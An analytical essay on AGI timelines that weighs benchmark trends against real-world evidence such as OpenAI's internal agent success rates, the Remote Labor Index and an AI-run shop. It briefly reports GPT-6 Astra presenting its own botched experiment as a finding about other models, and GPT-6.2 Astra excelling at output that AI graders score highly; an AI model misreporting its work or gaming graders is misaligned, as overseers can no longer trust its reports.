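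If these limits halve the pace of progress from the start of 2028, the year-long task arrives in spring 2029 instead of July 2028. This calculation starts from 40 hours in September 2026, with task length doubling every four months until 2028 and every eight months afterwards. Halving the pace is a harsh assumption, because it slows all progress and not only the part that comes from computing. thezvi quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, as saying that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing more efficiently. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The larger the role of spending, the more a shortage of money would slow progress.

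### What the pauses change

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no slowdown, but in 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic put off its next pretraining run.

These pauses hardly change the projected date. Even if a six-week delay like Anthropic's stopped all progress everywhere, it would move the date from July 2028 to early September. In practice, researchers keep working during a pause, and so do competitors. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model, and Google had released Gemini Neon. The date would slip past the end of 2028 only if all the leading companies stopped completely for more than five months.

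A lasting speed limit would delay progress much more. If a law halved the pace from January 2027, models would reach year-long tasks in early 2030. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not exceed them until they can monitor their models better. But he did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. So far no rule forces anyone to slow down, and forecasts that assume no slowdown are only slightly too early.

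The pauses make public trends harder to read. METR's public chart includes only models that companies have released, and Anthropic has now paused the general release of its most advanced models. If the chart flattens in 2027, AI progress may have slowed, or companies may simply not have released their best models.

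## Uneven ability across tasks: the jagged frontier

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index each describe a model with one number, but current models' abilities vary too much across kinds of desk work for one number to be enough. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, released a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Over the summer another Claude model had been managing a small shop in San Francisco, where it lost track of staff rules it had written and used up about $39,000 in five months.

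Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between the tasks AI does well and the tasks it fails at, because that boundary doesn't follow what people find easy or hard. Many doubters see these gaps in AI's abilities as the main reason to think AGI isn't close.

### An experiment with 758 consultants

The term dates from 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) described how AI could improve people's work on one task and worsen it on another that was part of the same job and looked about as difficult. The paper's results concern GPT-4, but they can look newer than they are because a journal published it only in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

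The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some had to complete 18 tasks involved in developing a product and planning its launch. Others had to solve a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4 by making the answer depend on comparing a spreadsheet with interviews.

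Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises the results. On the product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. GPT-4 presumably gave some of the consultants who used it a plausible wrong answer, and nothing in the case indicated that GPT-4 couldn't solve it.

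The researchers picked the case because GPT-4 would fail it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a consultant's work lay beyond the frontier, even in 2023. It also measured how well people worked with AI, while the term "jagged frontier" now usually refers to the abilities of the AI alone.

Unevenness here means that a model's ability differs between tasks. For example, a model might balance a set of accounts correctly every time but never draw a readable chart, and running it again won't help. This is different from being unreliable at one task, such as balancing the accounts correctly on only six attempts out of ten, where running the model again or checking its work may be enough. GPT-5 had both problems in METR's tests, failing some tasks of around two hours every time and others only sometimes.

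A chess program is narrow because it can only play chess. Current models are general in the sense that they can attempt almost any desk job, but they do some tasks better than others.

People also complain that models can't learn on the job. A new shop manager who forgets to order milk in her first week will probably remember in her second. A model can keep notes, but the model itself generally stays the same until its maker trains a new one, so it may repeat a mistake for months. This may be the most serious gap in models' abilities, because people close their other gaps by learning.

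### The argument from gaps

1. AGI has to be competent at nearly all cognitive work.
2. Current models have deep gaps, meaning kinds of ordinary work that they do far worse than a skilled person.
3. Gaps like these close slowly, even while models improve quickly at what they already do well.
4. So AGI is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2028.

The first premise follows from the definition of AGI, and there is good evidence for the second. People disagree mainly about the third. The argument also doesn't apply to a superhuman AI researcher, which needs to be good at only one kind of work.

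Gaps in a model's abilities can matter more than its average score suggests. Suppose a project has ten parts and fails if any part fails. A model succeeds 95% of the time on nine of them and 25% of the time on the tenth. If success on one part doesn't affect the others, the project succeeds with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.25, or about 16%.

| Change | Average over the ten parts | Whole project succeeds |
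|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 16% |
| The nine strong parts become perfect | 92.5% | 25% |
| The weak part rises to 95% | 95% | 60% |
| A person does the weak part without fail | n/a | 63% |

If a developer perfected everything its model already does well, the project would still fail three times out of four because of the one weak part. Repairing that part would nearly quadruple the success rate, so a model's usefulness may hardly change for a year and then jump. In real projects, a worker who notices a failure can try again, which raises the success rate. If the model noticed half its failures and retried each of those once, it would finish about 27% of projects instead of 16%.

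Something like this happened in the office-work tests that Epoch AI published in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its staff, yet their work on every task would have needed revision or rejection. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the other models.

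*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows the same problem with averages. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten parts, each worth ten points, and gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. If the ten parts were multiplied like the parts of the project, GPT-5 would score zero. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models would surely do better on some parts. But improvement in mathematics can't raise the total, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for it.

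### Mathematics

AI's abilities have risen most in research mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, no language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem until May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on a conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September.

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers by one of its models, on hundreds of problems. One result was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the proof would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the other papers later had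 to be corrected or withdrawn.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, independent mathematicians said that several checking programs had accepted all the steps. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

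Lean can check that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. That is far less work than reading the proof, so a fatal error now looks unlikely. Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis also requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a two-year wait.

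The result doesn't show that Claude could have done this alone. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach and credits Claude with rapid progress near the end. On the same day, a Stanford mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. OpenAI's October papers are probably better evidence of what a model can do with little human help, since it is hard to see how people could have closely guided hundreds of them.

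Models are easier to train on mathematics than on most work because a program can check whether a formal proof is valid. A developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward only the attempts that pass. A shop, by contrast, produces one set of accounts a month, and a good month may be luck. *Understanding AI* therefore raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

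### Freelance work and prose

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and it succeeds if human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

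When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Nearly half of the failures were amateurish, more than a third were incomplete, and some were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. On 10 November it was 41.3%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

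The July results also give reason for caution about extrapolating time horizons. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse, and possibly slightly better, on projects that took people longer. The models still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The length of a task predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well in software, but not in this wider collection. A forecast that models will do year-long software tasks in July 2028 is therefore little guide to when they will be able to do even an afternoon of an architect's work.

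Many of the projects require professional programs operated with a mouse and a screen, and the Center for AI Safety describes using them as agents' weakest skill. When one client wanted a bathroom redesigned, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. The Center also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. A judge has to inspect the 3D model in the software to find its faults, so an AI judge that is bad at using the software will miss the same faults as the AI worker.

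Prose is harder to assess because good judges disagree about it. Hendrycks thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing, while thezvi calls AIs "remarkably bad" at it and quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds it very hard to get good prose out of them. She gives models the lead-up to a scene from an obscure detective novel, and says they write better when she asks them to predict what comes next than when she asks them to write. If she is right, part of the problem may be how models write by default rather than a lack of ability.

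Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, thinks the gaps have changed in kind. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines narrowly as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced a website covering 35 major works. He found no major errors and thinks the website would have taken people months to make.

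But the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without taking into account what Auden had said about it. It corrected each fault within minutes once someone pointed it out, but found none of them on its own. That is tolerable for a customer who can recognize good work, but not for an employer who wants to leave the work to the model.

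### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Sometimes it isn't clear how large a gap is. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

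The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. For the lower score, ARC Prize used its standard harness, which doesn't favour any company. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. During a long game, the record of past moves may outgrow the context, and the harness can then keep only part of it. If it drops the discovery that a blue square opens a door, the model has to work that out again.

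The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, because a common harness keeps other differences small. But nobody uses a model without software around it, so 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do, provided OpenAI's features help with long tasks in general. If they suited these games in particular, the higher score would partly measure the skill of OpenAI's engineers.

For forecasts of AGI, the difference between the scores is more interesting than either score. Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, but under the standard harness it often failed to use what it had learned, or hit some other limit that the software could remove. Such a gap may close without a better model. But winning a game with fixed rules is a long way from learning a job over several months, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

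### How quickly the gaps close

Several of the worst gaps have narrowed very fast:

| Weak spot | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Controlling a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) | 27.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 64.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

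The robot scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The two models are only about ten weeks apart. AGI as defined here doesn't require robot control, but the gain is striking because Anthropic says it extends to tasks the model was never explicitly trained on.

The Center for AI Safety says that the best score on freelance projects has been doubling every three months. That can't last, because two more doublings would take it above 100%. A forecaster can allow for the ceiling by extrapolating the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. In just over a year, the best agent's results went from 6 successes and 234 failures to about 99 successes and 141 failures, a 27-fold improvement in the odds. If the odds keep improving at that rate, the best model will pass 90% around September 2027. However, the current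 best agent, Fable 5.2, may be an outlier, and the same calculation using Opus 5.5 gives mid-2028.

Both dates fall before the end of 2028, which counts against the premise that gaps close slowly. But they depend on the remaining projects being only somewhat harder than the ones models can already do. They also leave out a lot of work, because the index has no projects that involve talking to the client or waiting months for results. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

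The gaps in the table are also easier to close because someone has measured them. A developer can see whether a change has improved its score, and if the score doesn't improve, rivals will advertise theirs. There is no agreed score for taste or for knowing when to ask a question, so progress on these may be slower, and it would be hard to tell whether it was.

Some gaps have even reopened. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was over. He also finds the model very good at producing output that an AI grader will mark highly, which may partly explain the failure. If a developer trains a model against a grader that rewards solving hard problems, the model can get worse at things the grader doesn't score. Sam Altman conceded that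 OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with.

The same model leads a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering. Customers can get around this gap by giving the programming to Claude. As long as different companies' models have different weaknesses, a combination will be less uneven than any single model, though it won't help with weaknesses they share.

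So the third premise is wrong as a general rule, though it may be true of the gaps nobody can measure well. The importance of those gaps for AGI is easier to judge in a real business than in a benchmark.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in spring 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna, which ran on Claude, had $100,000, a bank card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, including books, candles and games, and interviewed and hired the staff. Andon Labs helped with harder tasks such as permits, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

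The balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which cites an article in Time. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. The two accounts conflict, possibly because Entrepreneur mistook the money left for the money lost.

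The loss alone is weak evidence that Luna ran the shop badly. The rent is $7,500 a month, so if it comes out of Luna's account, five months of rent would be $37,500, nearly the whole loss. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, and without one in the same premises for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, blames the AI's decisions for part of it.

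Luna's mistakes are more informative. It approved every request for time off, including some that left no staff and forced the shop to close. It posted an employee's salary where colleagues could see it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own staff handbook and did nothing effective for months. It recommended dismissal only after someone at Andon Labs told it to look for the rules and asked what Petersson admits was a leading question. An employee told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

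Andon Labs also handed an AI agent a café in Stockholm, which seems to have had a better start, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But that was after two weeks, when many customers may have come out of curiosity.

A newer model might have run the shop better. In August Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 8.3% of the freelance projects, a fifth of Fable 5.2's score. Mollick came close to testing this when he told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments.

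Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan. But he stopped before the business opened because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. His test therefore shows that Fable 5.2 can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

Better software might have prevented some of Luna's mistakes. A simple program could load the handbook every morning and flag anyone who was late, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that help with memory can improve performance enormously. But Petersson says agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them directly. An engineer can add a reminder about lateness only after someone notices that lateness is a problem, and much of a manager's job is noticing such problems in the first place.

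Defenders of short timelines also point out that people's abilities are uneven too. Many fine mathematicians would make terrible shopkeepers, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that a mind with gaps can't be intelligent, but a weaker answer to the argument here, because the definition of AGI compares AI with skilled people in each kind of work, and no single human would pass. A mathematician who took over a shop could also do badly for three months and then improve, whereas Luna's employers were still reminding it of its own rules in the fifth month.

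If models could learn from their work as people do, most of their other gaps would matter much less, because buyers could tolerate a bad first month while the model learned. Such a breakthrough is quite possible before the end of 2028, and it would probably make forecasts based on today's gaps badly wrong. Without one, developers have to find and fix the gaps one by one, which they have done quickly where they had a score to measure progress.

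A system with Luna's faults could still transform research. A laboratory doesn't need its theorem prover to manage staff, and it can pay people to do whatever the system does badly. If a person reliably does the weak part of the ten-part project, the success rate rises from 16% to 63% with the same model. Mollick suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt at his business. Those hours may be a small cost to a company, but a system that needs them doesn't meet the full definition of AGI.

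## Success on tests and success at real work

METR's tests in November 2026 put GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a working week. That same month OpenAI, which makes Astra, reported that its agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both figures concern software and AI research, so AI's poor performance at running a shop can't explain the difference.

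External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A learner driver who parks perfectly between cones in an empty yard may still struggle on a busy street. Similarly, a model that does well on a benchmark may do much worse on work that somebody needs. This risk is especially high for forecasts of automated AI research, because most of the trends they use come from tests, while the milestone they predict is about replacing employees.

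### What test designers leave out

Suppose a company wants to turn a past job into a benchmark task. A customer had complained that an online shop was slow. A programmer asked which pages were slow, traced the problem to a database that another team owned, persuaded that team to change it, and decided that the remaining delay wasn't worth fixing. A program can't grade most of that work, so the task's designer keeps only the database fault, supplies the files, asks for a search that takes under a second, and writes an automatic check. This is a fair test of repairing databases, but the designer has already done much of the original job by working out what the problem was.

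Lee describes most benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. He points out that at work, people may not know which task needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. One is that few of the tasks require an agent to be careful with a limited resource. At an AI company, for example, an agent that tries ten approaches may use up computing power that another team wanted.

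Human markers solve only part of the problem. For GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared work by people and models without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly every sector. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that models did best when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules. They seemed to do less well in occupations where a person builds connections slowly or has to guess what a client wants.

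Better scores seem to go with more use, but only loosely. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compares 19 kinds of business department, such as engineering and marketing. Departments tended to increase their use of frontier models faster where GPT-5.6 improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34. That accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with only 19 departments, a correlation this large would arise by chance roughly one time in six. People may also use a model more without getting better work from it.

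A test can also understate AI's usefulness, because the model usually works alone. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", which puts a money value on what agents achieve on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise. METR hopes this measure will be easier to relate to practical usefulness, but warns that it counts only what agents do by themselves, and people and AI working together might do considerably better.

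### How OpenAI counts success

OpenAI has tried to avoid these problems by studying tasks its own researchers give to agents. In its first report, on 6 September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, since nobody had timed people doing them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

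The second report, on 18 November, uses an updated method and gives rates for success without human intervention. This is a stricter standard, so a reader shouldn't join the two reports into one series. OpenAI estimates that agents completed these shares of tasks on their own:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are percentages of delegated tasks, and researchers don't delegate everything. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. If researchers keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate across all research tasks of the same length would be lower than 46%.

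The September method also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are hard to judge, the reported success rate is 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The hard-to-judge tasks are probably the ones with the vaguest goals. Excluding them gives the count some of the same bias as a benchmark, even though every task in it is real.

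Another weakness is that OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. On the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects, an AI judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as human judges did. OpenAI's classifier had an advantage over that judge because OpenAI counted tasks whose outcomes it could check. But the classifier may well have counted a task as a success if a fault came to light only weeks later.

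OpenAI had announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the intern works under human direction and would fail fairly often without it.

### Easy and hard kinds of research

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for broad categories such as analysis. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, gives two more figures for specific tasks.

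| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run watches for signs of trouble and reports them, while one that writes the code for running a finished model has to fit that code into a large existing system, where a small mistake can slow the service for everybody. This difference probably explains some of the spread, but monitoring tasks may also be shorter, and the table doesn't compare tasks of equal length.

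The spread affects how to interpret the headline increase, because OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents always succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 22% to 60% of the work in the two-to-four-hour group, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) concludes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

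The change could also have had the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents more high-level work and longer tasks. If the two-to-four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the agents improved more than the success rates suggest. Some of the increase is probably real, since OpenAI released much better models between those months, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

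### Judgement, bad code and new ideas

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI complained that the agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before using it in large experiments. TechRadar adds that agents are weak at planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can need a lot of correction. But researchers could now test an experimental tool in a day instead of several.

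OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

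This is a modest change in one area between two models about ten weeks apart, and the evidence for it is a few people's memories of who thought of what. Still, it is a reason not to assume that humans will always have better judgement. One pretraining researcher believed he was better than the agents at picking ideas but had "no confidence" that this would last.

Researchers valued the agents highly despite these complaints. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Researchers don't pay for this themselves, and some of the increase may come from more expensive models. In a survey of what 101 staff would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without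 them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

These answers are compatible with the 46% success rate, because an agent that fails at half its tasks can still be worth using if its user can start four at once and spot the failures quickly. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at a time at their daily peak. But it takes a researcher to spot the failures, so the survey is evidence that agents make good assistants, not that OpenAI could do without its staff.

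### Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who holds that extrapolating METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and similar measures leads to "very short timelines". Hanania replies with a chart by Ramez Naam, who thinks data from inside AI companies show that such extrapolations are badly wrong.

Naam argues as follows:

1. Forecasters measure AI by the length of task it can complete, and they take the lengths from benchmarks.
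2. At 80% success, benchmark-based estimates give current models tasks of several hours.
3. On real tasks at 80% success, agents manage about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.
4. The benchmark-based estimates are therefore about 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.
5. At OpenAI the real 80% length also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts require, so the gap is widening.

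Naam concludes that imminent superintelligence is much less likely than it looks from the charts. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be the next to do so.

His choice of 80% is reasonable for work that people want to hand over completely. In May, Marcus made a similar complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* about METR's usual 50% standard, which he thinks leaves out reliability altogether.

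OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 16 minutes. The check treats 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups of tasks and fits a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, through October's 46% and 35%. The curve reaches 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, since Naam's figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't, but it makes his number believable.

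Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards because some failures aren't the agent's fault. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. He says that uncertainty about these cases doesn't change his conclusions much. On the simple curve, assuming that 10% of tasks were impossible raises the 80% length from 16 minutes to 26. Assuming 20% raises it to 44 minutes, which is still a twelfth of the benchmark-based estimate.

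The other side of Naam's comparison is less certain. His 33-fold gap implies a time horizon of nearly nine hours (33 times 16 minutes) at 80% success, but nobody measured an OpenAI model at that level. He estimated it using his rule of thumb for converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. The longest 80% horizon that METR had directly measured by May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview, which would make the gap about twelvefold. Astra is newer and would surely do better than Mythos Preview, so the right multiple for OpenAI is probably between 12 and 33, or higher if Naam's rule underestimates Astra.

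Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it can show a gap but not a trend. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. Its Fable 5.2 did far better than any rival on freelance projects, and it is quite possible that agents at Anthropic also do better on real research, but outsiders can't tell.

### Faster experts and a shared trend

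The forecasters can attribute part of the gap to familiarity, since people who know a project may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that takes METR's programmers ten hours may appear in OpenAI's figures as one hour. Dividing Naam's multiples by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times. Naam acknowledges that METR and AI 2027 predicted a discrepancy.

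This reply explains the gap but doesn't support the predicted dates. A company that wants to replace its researchers has to replace people who know the project. If those people are ten times faster than METR's programmers, AI will be able to do year-long tasks about 13 months later than METR's trend suggests.

Forecasters can also answer that the trend matters more than the current level. Naam himself notes that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if real tasks follow the same trend as METR's, with one doubling every four months, performance on real tasks trails performance on the tests by about 20 months. If faster experts explain a factor of ten, that accounts for 13 of those months, and setting them aside leaves a delay of seven months.

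That answer works only if real performance is in fact growing as fast as test performance, and OpenAI's rates for March and October allow a crude test of that. The same curve, fitted to each month, gives these lengths:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

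These results give both sides some support. At 35% and 50% success, the length of real task that agents can complete has been growing almost as fast as METR's horizon. The quick growth is clear even without the curve, since agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on two-to-four-hour tasks. At 80% success, growth has been very slow, which agrees with Naam's reading of OpenAI's data. Agents seem to have got much better at long tasks without getting much more dependable at short ones.

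The bottom row is the least reliable, because it extends a curve well beyond the two groups of tasks it comes from. It is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 20% of tasks in each month had no solution, the 80% length went from 19 minutes to 44, and the doubling time falls from 19 months to six. Naam's estimate is more reliable than this one because he used month-by-month figures for tasks of several lengths. But the adjustments weaken his claim that the gap is growing quickly more than his claim that AI falls well short of its test results.

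If the 50% row is the right guide and the rate holds, going from 2.2 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours will take almost ten doublings. At five months each, agents would reach year-long research tasks near the end of 2030. Extrapolating from METR's tests gave July 2028. At four months each, the date would be early 2030, still outside the window. A company might not need agents that can work alone for a year before it could replace its researchers, and AI's help with research could shorten the doublings. Unless at least one of these proves true, OpenAI's own records point to a later date than the benchmarks do.

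### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

OpenAI's survey relies on researchers knowing how much agents help them. A randomised trial in early 2025 gave METR reason to doubt that they do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

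The result is out of date as a measure of AI, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7's time horizon was about an hour. It is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the programmers had done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. OpenAI's researchers have far better agents, and it is hard to believe they would give up 40% of their colleagues for tools that slow them down. But their answers could easily still be too high.

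METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Returning programmers now finished about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, but in both groups the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial couldn't measure how much AI helped with those tasks. METR decided to change the design. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI is also some evidence that they had come to rely on it.

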